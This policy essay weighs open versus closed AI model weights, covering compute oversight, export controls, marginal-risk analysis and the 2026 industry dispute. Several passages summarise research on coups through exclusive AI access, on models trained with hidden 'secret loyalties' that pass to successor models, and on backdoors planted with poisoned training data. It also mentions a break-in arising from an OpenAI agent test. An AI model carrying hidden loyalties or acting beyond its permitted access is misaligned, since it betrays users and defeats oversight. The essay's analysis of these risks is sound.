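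These records end at the sale unless someone keeps following up with the buyer. Megaspeed's suspected smuggling shows how hard it can be to establish where chips went. Barnett thinks governments could track new chips much more easily than chips already sold. Chips could also count and report their own operations, but Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

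None of this does much about individuals. A gaming graphics card is enough to fine-tune a small model, and the shop cannot know whether the buyer wants it for games. Requiring a licence for such cards would burden millions of people, and regulators would learn almost nothing about any of them.

### Export controls before and after publication

In January 2025, the Biden administration created a US export control on the weights of closed AI models (Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025)). *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the control exempted published weights, so developers could avoid it by publishing theirs. The Trump administration never enforced the control and formally removed it in November 2026.

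Officials can still restrict a particular model, as they did with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Even those restrictions departed from BIS's earlier position that foreigners who use software on an American server without downloading it are not receiving an export.

| Control | Before the weights are public | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for a named model | Can stop the developer from giving foreigners access or a copy | Cannot recall copies |
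| The 2025 control on weights, now removed | Covered some closed models | Did not apply |
| Limits on chips and rented computing | Can slow the training of a model | Can limit how many copies a restricted company runs |
| Blacklisting the developer | Can cut it off from American technology | Leaves its existing models online |

Khawam argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points in the chain. The table suggests that chips and computing power are the most useful of these points, because people need them to train a model and to run it on a large scale.

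Some people want export controls on open models themselves. Just Security objects that developers would have to check everyone who wanted the weights, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little about misuse at home. Export controls are poorly suited to domestic misuse because an American who misuses an American model has not exported anything. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering its own export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Such restrictions could reduce the supply of new open-weight models more than any American law could, but they would not affect those already online.

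### What the checks cost lawful users

Customer checks can require very different amounts of information. Egan and Heim's version needs each large customer's identity and a count of the chip-hours it uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes an international system to halt AI training, would have cloud providers log all access and usage under each user's identity and refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone unverified. The information could then reach people the customer never dealt with, such as the police. American police generally need a warrant to read files stored with a cloud company, but they can often get account and billing records with a subpoena.

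Monitoring how people use a finished model is even more intrusive. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) observes that checking each query affects privacy in a way that checking each training run does not. Training runs are usually business projects, but people may ask a chatbot about an illness or a divorce.

Errors are the other main drawback. Ansari's paper on hardware reports that software can distinguish AI training from other computing work with 95% accuracy when nobody is trying to evade detection. Recognising dangerous training is much harder, but suppose software could do it equally well. If 100 out of a million rental jobs were dangerous, it would flag 95 of them, along with 49,995 harmless jobs (5% of the other 999,900). Only about one flag in 527 would be correct. A provider that suspended every flagged customer would do far more harm than good, and one that investigated them all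 would need a large staff.

Companies may also find it cheaper to refuse whole groups of customers than to check them. Banks have closed the accounts of lawful charities and money-transfer firms for this reason. Anthropic cut off everyone in June because it couldn't tell which customers were foreign. A large company can recover from being cut off or go elsewhere, but a student with an unusual name and no credit history might lose access altogether. Any duty to check customers should therefore come with a duty to explain and reconsider refusals.

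Checks also favour large intermediaries, because identity systems and compliance lawyers cost a small cloud company more per customer. If small providers leave the market, the companies that remain gain power over who can do AI research.

### How long this can work

All these measures become weaker as training gets cheaper and more dispersed. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A home computer with eight graphics cards can perform about 1/4,000 of the American threshold in a year. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the time until that computer could match what a 10²⁶-operation model does today is:

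t = log 4,000 ÷ log r

This gives about seven and a half years for r = 3 and two years for r = 60. The range is too wide for a firm prediction, and nobody knows whether either rate will last. But even the slower rate leaves little time to introduce chips that count their own operations, which would take five and a half to eight years to become widespread, according to the estimate Ansari cites.

In future, training may also no longer need one large data centre. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two forms of this. In distributed training, one company coordinates several data centres, so a regulator can still question that company. In decentralised training, many people contribute chips over the internet with no central coordinator, so a regulator might have nobody it could order to stop. When they wrote, start-ups had already trained models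 with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, but these scored worse than conventionally trained models of similar size, and no project was fully decentralised.

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that governments should act soon to keep the option of restraining AI. He thinks compute-based oversight would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Kryś and colleagues are less alarmed. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because decentralised training needs as much compute as centralised training and those companies can adopt any improvement too. They also see benefits in decentralised training, such as community-owned models and the use of private data that never leaves its owner. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models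 stay well behind the frontier and defences improve in time.

Their disagreement is partly about which harms matter most. Kryś and colleagues point out that running an open-weight model at scale still takes specialised chips that most people cannot afford. Cloud companies could therefore remain useful against something like the Hugging Face break-in, which involved hundreds of agents, long after training can no longer be observed. They would be much less useful against a person who needs only one copy of a model running at home to explain how to make a virus.

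## Open access, accountability and the concentration of control

Hosts, cloud companies and chip sellers can't see what someone does with a copy of a model at home. The only dependable way to prevent such private use is for developers not to publish the weights. But then the developer, along with any government that can give it orders, decides who may use the model and for what. Open release spreads that power among a great many people, and nobody can supervise them.

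### What open and closed models each allow

Anyone with suitable hardware can test an open-weight model without asking permission, and can keep using it whatever happens to the developer. Any company with servers can sell access to the same open model, so competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing, according to *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York.

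This independence mattered during the Hugging Face break-in, when closed models' safeguards blocked the company's requests for help and it turned to GLM-5.2 instead.

Access to a model's weights doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its flaws. The security company CrowdStrike found in 2025 that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned topics such as Tibet. Testers could discover this by varying their requests. Hidden behavior that only a secret phrase triggers is much harder to find, and the Manhattan Institute cites research in which as few as 250 poisoned training documents were enough to plant it. The institute also says there is no public evidence that a state has done this to a Chinese model.

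The developer of a closed model can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but that withdrawal also cut off every lawful customer. Anyone who had downloaded the weights, whether a hospital or a criminal, could have kept using the model.

### Why restricting models could be dangerous

Howard's case against licensing AI models includes the surveillance of home computers, but his main objection is that licensing would create a severe imbalance of power. He argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe for every use, just as nobody can make a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat. A government that wants to rule out misuse therefore has to deny the public access to the model itself and limit them to a restricted service, such as a chatbot.

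The developer's staff still have the full version. They can use it to build the next model faster than outsiders could, so their lead grows. Everyone else who wants power then has a reason to steal the weights, train a rival model, or get a senior job at the company or the agency that regulates it. Howard thinks this could end with a few groups more powerful than any state. A licensing board would make things worse, because it would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world, and companies would try to capture the board.

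Howard is right that a restricted service is no substitute for the full model, but his suggestion that publishing the weights would restore the balance is less convincing. Someone who downloads a model may be able to run one copy, while a company with a hundred thousand chips can run a vast number. Open models also trail the best closed ones by months, so insiders would still have the newest system to themselves unless they published it as soon as it was ready.

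Howard also argues that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. He concludes that governments should regulate risky uses and require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. But the Hugging Face break-in came from one of OpenAI's own tests, not from a customer's use. Howard could reply that giving an agent access to a network is already a use. Rules on use would then have to cover much of what developers do in private before a release, which is close to the regulation of development he opposes.

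### Exclusive access and coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the worry about power more specific in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They ask whether a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. The people best placed to do this are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, not the lone attackers whom Bostrom worried about. Part of their argument is that a leader could replace reluctant soldiers and officials with obedient machines. Another part concerns exclusive access:

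1. Advanced AI could make its users far better at hacking, designing weapons, planning strategy and persuading people.
2. If everyone had these abilities, rivals could keep each other in check.
3. The number of leading AI projects may shrink, because training costs are rising, AI that does AI research could widen the leader's advantage, and a government might merge projects for security.
4. Fewer people inside each project may have access, because companies will restrict dangerous abilities and replace many of the researchers who now need them.
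5. One executive or official could therefore gain abilities that nobody else has, and perhaps hide them.

Such a person might hack an army's robots, build weapons in secret, or use AI to plan a more ordinary political takeover. They could also train models to have "secret loyalties", so that the models appear to serve their users but obey someone else. If a company's models build their own successors, a loyalty hidden in one generation could pass to the next and eventually reach military systems. The plotters would not need to control a whole army, either. Davidson and his co-authors count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and say a few battalions have sometimes been enough.

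The scenarios Davidson and his co-authors describe depend on AI that surpasses top human experts in several fields, which was far beyond what existed when they wrote. The scenarios are illustrations, not evidence that anyone is planning a coup. Davidson and his co-authors concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they recommend, though they expect some leaders to try only if it looks easy. The risk is considerably higher if one project is far ahead than if several have similar models.

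Current American laws do little about hidden AI abilities. Three states require summaries of internal risks, but these go only to officials, so they offer little protection if one of those officials is trying to seize power.

### Sharing access without publishing the weights

If exclusive access were the only danger, the best policy would be to make every ability public. Forethought rejects this because some abilities, such as designing weapons, are dangerous for the public to have. It wants developers to share those abilities among several independent institutions, such as auditors, government testing bodies and legislators from all the major parties. How widely they should share depends on the ability:

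- Military abilities should stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing their development and use.
- Hacking abilities should go first to people who secure critical systems, and to others later.
- The ability to do AI research should be available to a company's employees and auditors, so that they can detect secret loyalties.
- Strategic planning should usually be available to everyone.

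This is very different from open release, because the developer can still record what users do and remove anyone who misuses the model.

A developer's control over access becomes a weakness when the users are there to check the developer. The outside researchers who studied OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in had six days of access, at OpenAI's discretion. A developer may not readmit an auditor who finds something embarrassing, and a president who planned to stay in power illegally would have a strong reason to cut off the legislature's access first. Shared access is a dependable check only if the law guarantees it and no single person can suspend it.

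Seger and colleagues recommend similar arrangements as a less risky way to get many of the benefits of open release. Developers could give researchers and auditors deeper access than ordinary customers have, so that outsiders can evaluate the model. They could also release a model to more people in stages, and give the public a say in how they develop and govern AI. Seger and colleagues admit that these alternatives have shortcomings. Independence is probably the hardest benefit to replace, because a company may be able to ignore what outsiders say about how it runs its model, but people who have a copy can use it whatever the company does. Seger and colleagues expect that governments will have to enforce safe sharing through liability, licences or fines.

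### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

With ordinary software, publishing the code usually helps defenders more than attackers, because many people can look for flaws and one fix can protect everyone. Seger and colleagues expect this to be less true of highly capable models. Attackers can remove a published model's safeguards and learn of weaknesses they would not have found otherwise, while research into fixes is slow and expensive.

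A 2023 paper argued that models at the time were arguably not yet capable enough to cause the most extreme harms, but concluded that some future models would be too risky to release openly, "at least initially". A model that is too dangerous to publish this year might be safe to publish later, once society has better defences.

How long it takes to develop a defence depends on the kind of attack. A software company can often fix a flaw within days or weeks of learning about it. Amodei, in a July 2026 post for Anthropic, worries that biology will favour attackers much more strongly, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. If he is right, evidence that open models help people defend computer networks doesn't show that an open model is safe when used by someone who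 wants to start a pandemic.

### Measuring marginal risk

People who warn about open models sometimes count every harm that someone could do with one, including harm they could do just as easily without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) object to this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They want to measure marginal risk, which is the extra risk from an open model compared with closed models and existing tools such as search engines. Their method has six steps:

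1. Describe the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Gather evidence of how much risk open models add.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt some kind of attack. With existing tools 20 succeed, and with a new open model 30 would. The marginal risk is:

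30 − 20 = 10 successful attacks a year

The model accounts for 10 of the 30 attacks. Blaming it for all 30 exaggerates the danger, but the fact that attackers could already succeed without it is no reason to ignore those 10.

Kapoor and colleagues found that the research then available could not establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their own examples, they judged that open models added little risk in hacking but considerable risk in making fake sexual images of real people. Their judgment about hacking now needs updating in light of Epoch AI's browser attacks.

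The method is a clear improvement on counting every possible harm, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a government let developers publish any model that increased the number of successful attacks by no more than 10% over what was already possible. If ten models in a row reached that limit, the total increase would be:

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

Successful attacks would rise from 20 to about 52 a year, even though every model had passed the test. A regulator could avoid this by also comparing each model with what was possible at a fixed earlier date.

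The choice of baseline also matters when developers compete. After one company publishes a dangerous model, the next can truthfully say that its similar model adds almost no risk. The least careful developer would then set the standard for everyone. Closed models are a tricky baseline too, because one that refuses to help with a weapon offers an attacker much less than an open model with the same knowledge and no safeguards.

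### The 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

These arguments became a public dispute between companies in July 2026. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published a letter supporting open weights. Google and OpenAI joined them within days, and more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August.

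Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on open models without training their own or paying the highest prices for every task. Its signatories also want customers to be able to keep control of their data and change suppliers. On safety, they warn that a few closed models would be "single points of failure", and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They ask legislators to give researchers and start-ups more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions".

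The signatories admit that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Yet they want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense when a government can still limit the harm after the first case, but it is a poor rule for a model that could help start a pandemic, because thousands of people might have copies by the time anyone had demonstrated the harm.

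Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control, but did not accept that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

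He proposes mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed and whatever their country of origin. The tests would cover hacking, biology and whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. In June, Amodei had gone further and called for government power to block models that present unacceptable risks (Fiegerman, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Be Able to Block New Models*).

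Testing would settle some of the disagreement with evidence, which is the main attraction of Amodei's proposal. But the same rule would be harder on open developers, who can't fix a failed test by adding a filter.

Amodei also wants to deny advanced chips to China and stop companies from distilling American models on an industrial scale. He is more worried about authoritarian governments with powerful AI than about open weights, and says the most dangerous model might be one that a government trained in secret. Critics reply, according to The Decoder, that cutting off chips mainly speeds up China's development of its own chip industry.

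The positions have moved a little closer since July. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended open models in a private session with House members on 1 December. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* quotes a written statement in which he called for "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards" for both open and closed AI. Huang and Amodei now both accept some testing, but they have not agreed on whether the law should require it or what should happen to an open model that fails.

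### What each side stands to gain

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's business model helps predict its position on open models. OpenAI and Google are exceptions, since they signed the letter supporting open models but mostly offer closed ones.

| Party | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Supports open models and opposes early restrictions | More models mean more demand for its chips, and it has agreed to buy Hugging Face |
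| Microsoft | Signed the letter | Sells computing power and can host other developers' open models |
| Start-ups and their investors | Mostly support open models | Can build products without depending on OpenAI or Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Signed the letter, but wants a national framework and warns about distillation | Sells access mainly to closed models |
| Anthropic | Opposes a ban and wants mandatory tests | Sells access to closed models, and sold shares to the public in November |

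David Sacks accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it uses fear of AI to get rules that only it can easily follow. Fortune (2026) also quotes a critic who says Anthropic wants only itself and the US government to decide who can use very powerful AI. The critic relied partly on what others had told him about Amodei, so his claim is weak evidence of what Anthropic wants. Whatever Anthropic's motives, closed developers would benefit if open competitors had to withhold their best models.

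Even so, Anthropic's interests are mixed. Axios notes that restricting open models could make AI more expensive and slow its adoption, which might also hurt the largest developers. Anthropic has also supported costly requirements for itself. According to Axios, it backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and public reports on the results, while OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements.

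Politicians also have interests in the dispute. The Trump administration supports American open-weight models because they give start-ups cheaper options, and it reportedly exempts them from its voluntary review. In November Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, who had resigned over a personal scandal. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* reports, citing unnamed people, that President Trump and Vice-President Vance intervened personally, partly because they saw Huang as the protector of American open models. If so, the government influenced who ran one of the world's most powerful companies, partly to protect a technology that its supporters say will spread power more widely.

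Trump administration officials are less supportive of Chinese open models. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* reports that they have discussed making American companies state on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose that its customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Two Republican committee chairs want to go further and bar federal agencies and contractors from using such models, according to HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*. Either measure might reduce American dependence on China, but would probably do little to prevent misuse. As Amodei says of a ban on business use, people who want to misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

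### Opening models under conditions

Some proposals try to keep the benefits of open weights while making release depend on evidence of safety. The Manhattan Institute, for example, would require any AI company that claimed protection from antitrust law to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, and leading AI companies want Congress to protect them from it so that they can work together against theft, distillation and other security threats.

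The institute's main concern is competition with China. It says developers cannot plan around American open releases because these are voluntary and irregular. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face and American models for 36.5%. The institute also thinks American releases could be safer than Chinese ones. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8% for the American models. This difference matters less for open weights because a determined user can remove a model's refusals.

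The exchange would work only for models that are strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and of little use to rivals who want to copy a company's best work. The institute admits that this range may be narrow. It could disappear if Chinese developers started publishing dangerous models, since an American model of equal ability might then fail the evaluation. A company that didn't value the antitrust protection could decline the exchange. The protection might also let the largest companies cooperate in ways that hurt smaller ones, which would increase the concentration that open releases should reduce.

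Özcan and colleagues propose tiers instead of a single choice between open and closed. Most models could stay fully open. For a riskier model with clear scientific value, the developer could let only approved researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank controls access to its volunteers' health data. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without getting the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

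Approved downloads are the weakest of these tiers. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to selected researchers, and someone leaked them online within about a week. A leaked model can do wider harm than a leaked health record because it gives everyone the dangerous ability that the tier was meant to contain. A sandbox is safer, but it rules out studies that require changing the weights.

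Tiers also need a common standard. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. At about the same time, DeepSeek published an open model with few restrictions that scored higher on general tests. Those tests did not measure the dangers Anthropic had warned about, and no shared method existed for finding out whether the open model posed the same risk.

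Research on safeguards that survive fine-tuning could eventually allow more openness. In one approach, machine unlearning, researchers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model and leave the rest intact. They don't yet know whether it works on a large scale or whether someone could train the knowledge back in.

A developer could more easily delay open release, keeping a model closed while defenders prepare for it and publishing the weights later. A few months might be enough to fix most of the software flaws the model can find, but far too short to prepare for a new virus. A longer delay would also give the developer and its government more time with abilities nobody else has. Forethought warns that if AI begins to speed up its own development, a lead of even a few months could become an enormous advantage.

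### Four regimes compared

The table compares four ways of controlling access to a very capable model. Under "shared access", the developer keeps the weights, but several independent institutions have a legal right to use and test the model.

| Regime | Who can inspect the model | Who can stop misuse | Who can check the state | What happens after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed only | The developer and anyone it invites | The developer | The supplier, by refusing; courts and legislators, without a comparable model | The developer can fix or withdraw the model, if it notices and wants to |
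| Closed with shared access | The developer, auditors, government testers and legislators | The developer, and other institutions if the law lets them | Several institutions, as long as they keep their access | The developer can still withdraw the model, and others can expose an error it hides |
| Delayed open release after testing | Testers at first, then everyone | The developer before release; police, hosts and cloud companies afterwards, in part | Testers at first, then anyone with enough hardware | Fixable before release, permanent afterwards |
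| Open by default | Everyone | Police, hosts and cloud companies, in part | Anyone with enough hardware | Copies remain, and everyone else has to adapt |

Open weights can make a state easier to hold accountable, but they can also remove a check on its power. Journalists, opposition parties and courts could use an open model to search government records for abuses, and no official could order a supplier to cut them off. The state could also use the same model without a supplier's permission. Anthropic could refuse to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, but it would have had far less influence if the military could have downloaded an equally good model.

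Developers can withdraw a closed model, which is a reason to prefer closed models, but some mistakes with them are still irreversible. Forethought thinks a small group that used exclusive access to take over a country might then use AI to stay in power indefinitely. Howard similarly warns that the effects of restricting models may be impossible to undo. Governments are therefore comparing two permanent errors: letting anyone copy a dangerous model, and letting power become concentrated beyond remedy. They have no reliable estimate of how likely either is.

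The regimes also differ in how quickly outsiders would learn about an error. In a closed-only regime, the public might hear of a dangerous ability only if the developer, a regulator or an employee revealed it. With open weights, outsiders might find it within days, but so might people who wanted to exploit it. Shared access falls between these two, and its value depends mostly on whether the institutions involved have enough skilled staff to test the model, since a legislature's right to examine a model is of little use if nobody there knows how.

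No government can set rules for the whole world, and American rules would not stop Chinese developers from publishing their models. Amodei accepts that safety testing must be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they would endanger China too. Unless countries cooperate, even one that keeps all its own models closed has to prepare for open models from elsewhere.
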